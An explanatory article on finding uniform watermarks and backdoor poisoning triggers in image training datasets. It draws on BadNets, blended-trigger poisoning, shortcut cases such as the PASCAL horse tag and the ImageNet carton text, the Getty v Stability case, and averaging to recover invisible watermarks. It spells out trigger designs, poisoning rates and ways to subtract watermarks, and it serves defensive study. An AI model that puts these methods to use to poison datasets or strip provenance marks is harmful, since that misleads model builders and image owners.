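# Detecting uniform watermarks and poisoning triggers in image training data

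## What a uniform watermark is and how image datasets are cleaned

A uniform watermark is a pattern added in the same form to many images, regardless of their content. It can be as plain as a logo across a photograph or as slight as one altered pixel. A network trained on thousands of images with the same pattern may learn the pattern alongside the content of the pictures, or in place of it. Attackers exploit this to plant hidden behaviour in models. People who assemble training data try to find and remove the marked images, and their success depends heavily on whether the same pattern recurs across images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, survey the field and conclude that many older defences work against a patch that the attacker reuses, but work poorly when every image has a different pattern.

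### How a classifier picks up a pattern

An image classifier is a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training starts from images xᵢ that already have labels zᵢ. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim as finding the weights

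Θ* = argmin_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, and the loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. In practice the training program takes a batch of images, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats.

Any property of the pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with the object the label names. For example, if most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a large area of green predicts "cow" well enough and is easier to learn than the look of a cow (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *One-Pixel Shortcut*). Relying on such a property is usually called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

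Wu and colleagues also tested how small a shortcut can be. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they chose one pixel position and one colour and changed that pixel in every training image of the class. ResNet-18, a common network, classified 94.01% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training, but only 15.56% after training on the altered images. Guessing would give 10%. They then shuffled the pixel changes among the pictures, so that a picture of a ship might carry the pixel for "frog". The network's answer matched the pixel's class in 72.43% of cases.

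A network's preference for one feature over another depends only partly on reliability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label, and varied the sizes of the shapes. When the two colours were equally reliable, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. At a size ratio of four to one, it did so even when the larger shape's colour was less reliable. A fixed pattern that appears only on images of one label is both predictive and easy to extract.

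A watermark that appears equally often under every label doesn't help a classifier predict the label. But image generators learn to reproduce images, including any watermarks. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports removing watermarked training images to avoid unwanted artifacts in the generated images.

### Added patterns and stamped patches

To a computer an image x is a grid of numbers. The simplest way to mark it is to add a second grid δ of the same size:

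x' = x + δ

The values in δ are usually small. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its full range, and researchers generally treat changes within that limit as invisible.

The other common form is a stamped patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give a general formula for it:

x' = m⊙Δ + (1−m)⊙x

Here Δ is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the picture where m is 1, leaves it unchanged where m is 0, and blends with it for values in between. For example, if m is 0.2, a picture value of 100 and a pattern value of 200 combine to 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120.

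Adding a watermark shifts every image by the same amount, which preserves the differences between images. An opaque patch removes those differences in the pixels it covers, so a corner that would normally vary between photographs becomes constant. Blending reduces the differences without removing them. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a detector that uses this effect by looking for pixels that vary unusually little across suspect images.

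How much a pattern repeats shows up in the subscript on δ:

- A **uniform watermark** uses a single δ for every image that carries it. An attacker's sticker on a hundred assorted pictures counts as uniform even if the rest of the dataset is free of it.
- A **class-wise pattern** uses δ_y, one grid per label y. A dataset with ten classes has ten of them.
- A **sample-specific pattern** uses δᵢ, computed afresh for each image i. Fifty thousand images have fifty thousand different grids.

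Huang and colleagues tried class-wise and sample-specific noise, and remarked that class-wise noise is easier to produce but "may get more easily exposed". Someone with five thousand marked images of one class has the same δ over many different backgrounds, and can estimate what the images have in common without knowing in advance what to look for. A sample-specific δᵢ occurs in only one image, so there are no other copies to compare it with.

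Aseervatham and colleagues argue that fixed patterns are still the more realistic threat, because input-specific attacks require more of the attacker, such as control over the training algorithm. That is true of some backdoors but not of all varied patterns. For example, the sample-specific noise of Huang and colleagues requires access to the images but not to the training process.

### Attackers, owners and accidents

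Repeated patterns get into training data by three routes, of which attacks have the best-documented history. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets as the first backdoor attack to use poisoning, which means altering or mislabelling training images.

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a dishonest outside firm to train a network. In their first experiments, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They added triggered copies of some training images under a false label and retrained the network. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, at most 0.09% of triggered test images failed to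 get the attacker's label, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A customer who checked the network on ordinary digits would not notice the attack. The same method, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, produced a traffic-sign detector that read over 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

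In the same year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less to work with. Theirs could slip a few images into the training set but knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. They blended a whole picture k into each poisoned face, using

x' = α·k + (1−α)·x

which is the patch formula with the mask set to α everywhere. For k they used a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random noise. At α = 0.2 the cartoon is plainly visible and the noise is hard to spot. They added 115 noise-blended faces, all with the same false name, to a set of about 600,000 photographs, which makes a poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training set) of roughly 0.02%. When they later showed the network faces with the noise at α = 0.5, the attack success rate was 97.43%: that share of the triggered faces got the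 attacker's chosen name. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% without the attack.

Both papers describe dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have false labels. Later clean-label attacks leave the labels correct. They typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST, but require fewer capabilities of the attacker.

Image owners also add patterns. Huang and colleagues designed their noise for people who post photographs of themselves but do not want companies to train on those images. Artists' tools such as Glaze and Nightshade alter paintings and drawings before publication. Finally, patterns enter datasets by accident when people copy images from the web in bulk and collect stock-photo previews with agency logos printed on them.

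### From raw images to a cleaned dataset

Most cleaning is done for reasons unrelated to attackers. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe building an open dataset for text-to-image models from 2.9 billion image-caption pairs. From the two largest sources, they removed small images and images that a program rated low for visual appeal. After they merged in some smaller sources and did a first pass to remove duplicates, 121.1 million images remained. Filters for unsafe content reduced this to 118.6 million.

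The team removed duplicates with two methods. The first, a perceptual hash, condenses an image into a short code based on its coarsest light and dark areas, so a recompressed or resized copy gets nearly the same code. Because hashes are unreliable for flipped or cropped copies, the team used a copy-detection network for those, which describes each image by 512 numbers. They treated two images as copies if the similarity of their descriptions exceeded 0.75 (identical descriptions score 1), and kept the better one. That left 111.5 million images. The cut-off is a judgment, which the team checked by looking at pairs of images. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of permissively licensed images, made the same check with the same kind of features but was far more cautious about removing images. It considered a single cut-off of 0.95, then adopted a rule that removes even fewer, since permissively licensed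 images are hard to find.

Removing duplicates does little against a uniform watermark. It will catch one photograph that appears both with and without a logo, but not a thousand different photographs under the same faint pattern, because the photographs themselves are not duplicates.

The next steps are to score each image, pick a threshold and delete whatever scores above it. Aubin and colleagues ran two watermark detectors and deleted 3.36 million images that either rated as very likely to carry a mark. Their own detector accounted for 2.70 million of these. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a similar method, which excludes an image if either of two detectors gives it a high score. LongCat's detector detects visible marks, and none of MONET's stages tests for backdoor triggers.

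A detector can look for hidden patterns in an image's pixels, its frequency spectrum, or its feature representation. The frequency spectrum describes the image as a sum of ripples from very broad to very fine, and a pattern too faint to see may still stand out there. The feature representation is the list of numbers by which a layer of a trained network describes the image. Gu and colleagues found an early hint that examining this representation would work. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. Some detectors also need a clean reference set of images known to be unaltered.

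A badly chosen score misses the poisoned images at any reasonable threshold. Chen and colleagues averaged all the images in their poisoned training set, measured how far each one lay from the average, and deleted the farthest 5%. They tried this on two of their other attacks, one of which blended a faint pair of glasses onto faces. None of the deleted images was poisoned. A face with faint glasses is not unusual. The poisoned images differ from the rest in a feature they share with one another, which distance from the average does not measure.

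Deleting images does not repair a network that has already learned from them, so the last step is to train again on the remaining images. Aseervatham and colleagues first fit a small, simple network to the suspect data, assuming it will learn any trigger, and recover a candidate pattern from it. They stamp the candidate on images of other classes to see whether the labels flip. They then train a detector for that pattern and flag the images that contain it, and only then train the model they mean to use.

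Cleaning can also remove too much. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures, which cut the dataset from about 5 billion images to 3 billion, and then did no further filtering in order to keep a broad range of pictures. Its captions mention any remaining watermarks instead, so that the model can learn a logo as one more thing a picture may contain. This suits visible logos, but a caption can't mention a trigger that nobody has noticed.

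### What a detector's error rates mean

Researchers describe a detector by its true positive rate, the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags. Because poisoned images are rare, a detector with good rates can still flag more clean images than poisoned ones.

Suppose a dataset has a million images, 100 of them poisoned. A detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 99 of the poisoned images and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be poisoned. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for the detector to flag about as many clean images as poisoned ones.

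Whether this matters depends on what happens to the flagged images. A cleaner who deletes them all loses 1% of the data, which is usually acceptable. A cleaner who wants a person to check each one, or who wants to accuse somebody of an attack, has to go through about 10,000 images to find 99 poisoned ones. Misses also matter. With a true positive rate of 50%, 50 poisoned images would survive, which is close to the 57 that Chen and colleagues needed for a success rate above 90% with sunglasses as the trigger.

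Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the detector flags more poisoned images and more clean ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned image above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the million-image dataset, an AUC of 0.99 means that an average of about 10,000 clean images score above each poisoned one.

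Because AUC is an average, two detectors can have the same AUC but differ greatly in how useful they are for cleaning. Suppose one detector ranks 99 of the 100 poisoned images above every clean image and the last one at the bottom, while another ranks all 100 just below the top 1% of clean images. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but a cleaner using the first can remove 99 poisoned images without losing a clean one, while a cleaner using the second must delete about 10,000 clean images before reaching any poisoned ones.

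## Stock-photo logos and other accidental watermarks

The organisers of PASCAL VOC, for years a standard contest in image recognition, collected their photographs automatically from Flickr. Many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed it for many years. Nobody had planted the tag as an attack, but it worked as a trigger on at least one classifier.

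### A copyright tag on horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on the 2007 edition of the dataset, which has 9,963 images. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Both recognised horses well. To see which pixels they relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the classifier's score for a label, f(x), and passes it backwards through the calculation, dividing it at each step among the values that contributed to it. Every pixel p ends up with a share R_p, and the shares add up to the score:

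Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Heat maps of the shares showed that the network's score for "horse" came mainly from the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's score came mainly from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but made almost no difference to the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Its reliance on the tag had not shown up in test accuracy, because the test pictures had the same tags.

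Going through heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy, a tool that computes the maps for all images of a class and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. A person then only has to look at a few typical maps from each group. For the horse pictures it found four groups. In one, the score came from a horse and rider, and in another from hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it came from the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag is easy to find this way because it always sits in the same corner, which makes the heat maps look alike even when the photographs differ. A mark placed at random would probably be harder to group.

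SpRAy also found a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of each picture to make it square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue.

Heat maps can reveal a watermark that has little effect on test accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment with pictures of horses and zebras, in which a watermark on varying proportions of the training images indicated "zebra". With a quarter of the images marked, adding or removing the watermark changed test accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, while the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 parts of the picture in the combined heat maps. At the highest proportion, the model had learned nothing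 except the watermark, and its accuracy on unmarked pictures was 50%, the same as guessing. The PASCAL VOC tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures, which is in the range where heat maps are much more sensitive than accuracy.

### Chinese characters on cardboard boxes

One of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, is "carton". Many of its carton pictures for training have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that these were the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. None of the carton pictures used for validation have such a mark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, against 76% of images overall, so in this case the low accuracy was at least a hint that something was wrong.

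To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote "捷径捷径捷径" (the Chinese word for "shortcut", three times) in translucent white across every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall over all the models they tested was 10.7 points. On cartons accuracy went up instead, by 40 points for ResNet-50 and 26.7 on average. They repeated the ResNet-50 test with other texts:

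| Text of the watermark | Change in accuracy, all classes (points) | Change in accuracy, cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numerals one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

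The two columns measure different things. Arabic text lowers overall accuracy more than Japanese text does, but raises accuracy on cartons much less. Each validation class has only 50 pictures, so a gain of 4 points is two pictures. Part of the overall loss probably comes from the text obscuring the picture. The gain on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, and it is largest for text that looks most like the marks in the training set.

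The carton marks vary because different factories have different names, so they are not strictly a uniform watermark. The network learned a more general pattern, roughly "complicated characters across the middle", and it responds to words it never saw in training. A search for one exact grid of pixel values would probably miss this pattern, even though the trained network detects it easily.

The text also pushes networks toward classes other than "carton". When it was added, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" over all validation images rose by 7.56 percentage points, far less than the 26.7 points of lost accuracy, so many of the new mistakes must have gone to other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for such classes in *Mark My Words*. They put random strings of seven characters at random places on 998 ImageNet pictures and measured, for 20 networks, how well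 the score for each class separated the marked pictures from the originals. Besides "carton", the classes that responded to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The separation was much weaker with Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, and the most responsive classes were things that normally have writing on them, such as "web site" and "book jacket". In GoogLeNet, an older network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese strings.

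Someone who already has such a network can reduce the problem without retraining all of it. Bykov and colleagues ranked DenseNet-161's features by their response to Chinese characters, left out the most responsive 0.5%, and trained a new final layer to classify a different set of photographs. This greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the characters. Leaving out up to 10% of the features did not significantly affect its accuracy.

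A mark's position also affects whether a network can learn from it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) recounts that SpRAy exposed the carton shortcut in another network, VGG16. Carton pictures often also have a web address or time stamp in the bottom right corner, but networks are unlikely to have learned from those because the usual preparation of ImageNet pictures crops out the corners.

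The title of Li and colleagues' paper, "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", refers to the way removing one shortcut can make another worse. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in other styles, a standard way to stop a network from relying on texture. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points when the watermark was added, compared with 40 for the ordinary network.

### Filters for visible logos

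The carton shortcut persisted in models trained on more data. Li and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, and all did 12 to 16 points better on cartons with the watermark. A likely reason is that carton pictures in LAION's datasets, which some of these versions learned from, also have watermarks. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of links to web images with their captions. The largest, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion entries.

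LAION also has a public code repository, *watermark-detection* (2021), with datasets and tools for training a watermark classifier. The classifier learns from pictures labelled as watermarked or clean, then estimates the probability that a new picture has a watermark. The user chooses the cut-off. For Stable Diffusion 1.2, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, the developers kept images with an estimated probability below 0.5.

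That rule is fairly loose. If the probabilities are accurate, about four of every ten images that score 0.4 have a watermark, and all ten stay in the training set. If the probabilities are inaccurate, the number of watermarked images left could be higher or lower. Users of these tools often have little information about their accuracy. For example, Finetrainers published a copy of LAION's classifier as *laion-watermark-detection* with a link to the original code but no error rates. In *Wacky Misadventures in Detecting Watermarks*, the developer of JoyCaption, a captioning program, complains of knowing no good public detector and describes building one, which meant hiring people to label images.

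Newer projects, such as MONET and Kandinsky 5.0, use two detectors and exclude any image that either one flags. If each detector missed 10% of watermarks and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss only 1%. But two detectors are likely to fail on some of the same images, such as those with a faint logo on a busy background, so the real gain is smaller. Using two detectors also discards more clean images, because a false alarm from either one is enough to exclude an image. These filters don't catch invisible watermarks, which require the methods in the next section.

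### Getty's logo in generated pictures

The best public evidence of what gets past a watermark filter comes from a lawsuit, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty Images licenses photographs and shows them on its websites under a translucent grey banner with the company's name. Paying customers get a copy without the banner. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, partly because the model sometimes produced new pictures with a Getty banner on them. The High Court of Justice heard one expert from each side, and both agreed that Stable Diffusion generates the logo, often distorted, because some of its training images had it.

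They also agreed on why the model learns the logo alone. If a single watermarked photograph appears many times in the training data, the model memorises the whole photograph. To reproduce only the watermark, it probably has to see the watermark on many different pictures with different captions. The pictures then share the banner, which corresponds to the single δ of the previous section. A stock-photo agency produces such training data just by branding the pictures on its website.

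It is unclear how many images must carry a watermark before a model memorises it. The experts pointed to a study in which diffusion models memorised whole images that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times, but could not say whether the same range holds for watermarks. If it does, filtering has to be very thorough. If a million images in a dataset have the same logo and a filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 remain, which is more than three times the upper end of that range.

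There was no evidence that anyone had filtered watermarked images out of the data for version 1.1. Version 1.2 was trained with the 0.5 cut-off and still produced logos. Thomas Brox, Stability's expert, accepted that the filter had not solved the problem, and he could not say whether the cut-off was strict or how many watermarked images had passed it. Both experts thought it likely that later versions also used a filter, and that even the best filter would miss some watermarks.

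The two sides' experiments gave very different impressions of how often watermarks appear. Getty's expert, Hany Farid, and its solicitors wrote prompts designed to bring out the logo, many of them copied or reworded from Getty's own captions. They submitted between 16 and 22 watermarked pictures for each of five versions, from 1.2 to 2.1. About 2,600 attempts with such prompts on two later versions, XL and 1.6, produced no watermarks, although separate experiments by Getty produced one from XL and three from 1.6. Stability used 1,000 prompts chosen at random from a public collection to generate 4,000 pictures with each of four versions, and none of the pictures had a watermark.

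The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstate how common the logos are and that Stability's probably understate it, since the public collection seems to lean towards artists. Stability's sample was also too small to rule out a real problem. If 4,000 independent trials produce no logo, the usual statistical bound on the true rate is about 1 in 1,300, but four pictures from one prompt are not independent, so the limit is higher. Stability's founder said in October 2022 that users of its DreamStudio site had made more than 170 million images, and 1 in 1,300 of those would be about 130,000. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, concluded that she could not work out a probability from any of the experiments.

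She did find that real users had generated logos without trying to. Someone who asked version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging" got a Getty watermark. Another user asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that half of the results had something like a Getty watermark. In the first versions, the words "vector art" produced the logo of iStock, Getty's cheaper brand, both for a real user and in Getty's tests. The model had in effect learned the phrase as a trigger for the logo, presumably because iStock's pictures were common among training images with such captions.

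The High Court also found that Stability was removing Getty watermarks from its training data before it released XL. In an internal chat from March 2023, staff discussed an image of a steampunk musician with a Getty watermark, generated by an unfinished version of the model. One wrote that they had already removed Getty's images and that the watermark probably came from copies people had posted to Pinterest. Deleting everything from Getty's own web addresses would miss such copies, and finding them takes a detector that analyzes the image itself. Brox thought the small number of logos in images from XL and 1.6 suggested that Stability had used a better filter or some other way of finding Getty's images, but he had no documentation of either.

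Getty won a limited trade mark victory over the watermarks. The law firm CMS reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the court found infringement of the iStock mark by the first versions of Stable Diffusion and of the Getty Images marks by version 2.1. The court found none by XL or 1.6, for lack of evidence that anyone in Britain had generated a logo with them in ordinary use. Bird & Bird, Stability's own solicitors, stress in *Stability AI defeats Getty Images' copyright claims* that the judge called the infringement "extremely limited". Getty's remaining copyright claim failed because the model's weights are not an infringing copy of the photographs, as Faegre Drinker explains in *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

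### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose an attacker had added the factory names to ImageNet's carton images so that any picture with Chinese characters would be classified as a carton. The images and labels would be the same as they are now, and so would any network trained on them. A program that sees only the dataset therefore can't tell whether the names are an accidental watermark or a poisoning trigger.

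Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue more generally that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's cats and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, so a detector has no obvious reason to flag it. They also found triggers in unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes ImageNet classifiers more likely to predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which deer antlers had a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A birthday cake is a similar trigger in a dataset of captioned web images discussed later. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) states a parallel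 result for shortcuts, that two causal accounts can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, and several common detectors would miss the carton mark. Some rely on the trigger being small, but this one runs across the middle of the picture. Others rely on poisoned images not helping a model to classify clean ones, but the marked cartons are genuine cartons with correct labels, so they very likely do help. A third group relies on poisoned images being separable from clean ones in the network's feature representation. That looks more promising here, since SpRAy found the carton pattern by grouping heat maps, but an attacker who knows of such a defence can design poisoned images whose features resemble those of clean ones.

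Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin by which a model favours the correct label on images with the feature, when exactly k of its training images have it (the image under test is not among them). The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

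s_φ(k) = g_φ(k+1) − g_φ(k)

For example, an image of a rare dog breed helps a great deal with other dogs of that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the same number of images by at least some margin δ (here a single number, not the pattern of the previous section). The justification given is that an attack needs a strong trigger to work, and that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. The second point may not reassure someone cleaning a dataset, because the attacker's trigger still works when a natural feature is stronger, and it is the one the attacker knows about.

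To measure a feature's strength without knowing the feature in advance, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much including each training image changes the result on every other image. Including an image with a strong feature improves the results on other images that share it, so they looked for a group with unusually large mutual effects. An exact search takes too long, so they ran an approximate one 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scored each image by how often it appeared in the groups found.

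They tested this on eight attacks with small fixed triggers, such as a single black pixel or a black square, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The scores had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. After the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and trained again, the new models classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before cleaning. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. These are good results, but 100,000 training runs are feasible only for small networks and small datasets.

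One of the eight attacks at first violated the assumption because its trigger was too common. With 5% of the images poisoned, even half of the dataset contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the images instead of 50% fixed this, raising the AUC of the strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99. A logo on a large part of a web dataset could cause the same problem, and someone cleaning the dataset without knowing how common the logo is would have to try several subset sizes.

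Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method only on CIFAR-10, so it is not known whether it would pick out the carton watermark in ImageNet. The watermark would have to be a stronger feature than any other that appears in as many images, including the features shared by a whole breed of dog. The search also returns a strongest group when nobody has attacked the dataset, so someone has to look at the flagged images before deleting them. A person can easily tell that a factory's name is not part of a cardboard box and that a spaniel's ears are part of the dog, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

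## Invisible watermarks found by averaging and by comparing datasets

Once a program has flagged a logo or a factory's name, a person can see it and decide what to do, but many watermarks are too faint to see. The best known is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network, the encoder, adds the mark to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, checks for it later. According to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), more than 180 billion images and videos carried the mark by October 2026, when Google opened its detector to the public.

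Gowal and colleagues expect people who assemble training data to run such decoders routinely. But many watermarks have no public decoder, and someone cleaning a dataset may not know it contains a watermark. They can still look for one statistically, by averaging many images so that only what they share remains, or by comparing the dataset with images known to be clean.

### Why averaging exposes a fixed pattern

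Suppose someone has n images with the same pattern δ added to each, so that x'ᵢ = xᵢ + δ. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives

(1/n) Σᵢ x'ᵢ = δ + (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

Averaging n images keeps the pattern at full strength because it is the same in every image. The pictures vary, so at any given pixel one photograph has sky, another a dark coat and another a wall, and the average of many such values settles near an overall mean μ. If the values have a standard deviation of σ, their average typically differs from μ by about the standard error, σ/√n, so using four times as many images halves the error.

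For example, suppose the pattern adds 8 grey levels to a pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the limit that Huang and colleagues set for their noise. If the pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60, nobody could notice the added 8 in a single image. Over 5,000 images, however, the pixel's mean has a standard error of 60/√5000, or about 0.85. If the clean mean is known, subtracting it leaves roughly 8, which is 9.4 standard errors from zero and far too large to be chance.

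If only 5% of the 5,000 images have the mark, the average shifts by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 grey levels. That is 0.47 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from noise. In general, with a marked share p, the pattern stands out by

z = p·δ·√n / σ

standard errors, where δ is its value at that pixel. Because p is outside the square root, making up for a drop from 100% to 5% takes 400 times as many images, or two million in this example.

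The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The cleaner knows μ exactly. Estimating it from another 5,000 clean photographs adds a second error of the same size, which reduces the 9.4 standard errors to 6.7.
- The photographs are unrelated. Five thousand frames from a few films would average out much less well.
- The pattern falls on the same pixels in every image, which is no longer true after cropping or resizing, and no pixel is already so bright that adding 8 would exceed 255.
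- Only one pixel counts. A real pattern covers thousands, and many weak hints can add up to strong evidence, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that they add less than their number suggests.

An average shows that a pattern exists but not which images have it. To find those images, the cleaner can subtract the mean from each image, multiply the result by the recovered pattern pixel by pixel, and add up the products to get a score. If the pattern is +8 or −8 at each of the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, and the image's pixels are unrelated to one another, marked images would on average score 34 standard deviations above clean ones. The gap is smaller in real photographs, especially for smooth patterns, but recovering the pattern is usually harder than finding the marked images. The same arithmetic applies to the images of a single label, and averaging them exposes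 the class-wise noise described in the next section.

### Which watermarks an average reveals

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, tried averaging on ten image watermarks. They call a watermark content-agnostic if it depends little or not at all on the picture, which makes it a uniform watermark, at least among images with the same hidden message. Content-adaptive watermarks are sample-specific patterns because the encoder fits them to the picture.

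The researchers estimated each pattern as the average of the marked images minus the average of clean ones:

δ̂ = (1/n) (Σᵢ x'ᵢ − Σᵢ xᵢ)

They averaged between 5 and 5,000 images. The clean images were either the originals of the marked ones, so that each picture's content largely cancelled out, or unrelated photographs. For nearly all the watermarks, more than 50 images were enough to leave almost no visible remnants of the pictures in the estimate when the originals were used, and more than 100 were needed with unrelated photographs. An estimate that looks clean may still be imprecise. In the example above, the standard error with 100 images is 6 grey levels, nearly as large as the pattern.

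The content-agnostic watermarks had recognisable shapes. DwtDctSvd, an older method that changes an image's frequency values, produced vertical lines like a barcode. RoSteALS, which uses a neural network, produced a grid of unevenly lit patches. Tree-Ring produced ripples spreading from the corners. This is more surprising because Tree-Ring marks the random noise that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, turns into a picture step by step. It puts a ring into the noise's frequency spectrum, and some of that mark passes through the whole process unchanged. The ripples in the average closely match the original ring.

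Averages of the content-adaptive watermarks showed much less. With the originals available, the HiDDeN pattern faded to nothing as the number of images grew. RivaGAN left a greenish tint and Stable Signature a faint repeating grid. Yang and colleagues tested whether an average had captured the actual mark by subtracting it from marked images and running the watermark's own decoder. With 5,000 images and their originals, the RoSteALS decoder's accuracy on the hidden bits fell from 99% to 24%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the average clearly contained the mark. The HiDDeN decoder's accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. RivaGAN's and Stable Signature's results hardly changed either, so the tint and the grid were probably by-products.

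A watermark can be nearly uniform even if its encoder takes the picture as input. In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, Dong, Li and Wang (2026) averaged the changes that an encoder made to 100 images with the same message and added the result to unrelated images. The watermark's score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of bits the decoder then reads correctly, or 0 if that is negative. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect reading. CIN scored 1.00, VINE (a method from 2025) scored 0.99, and MBRS scored 0.98, while HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. All five are neural networks that take in both the picture and the message, but CIN, VINE and MBRS had learned to make practically the same changes to every picture. For these three, an average over only five images showed a consistent pattern.

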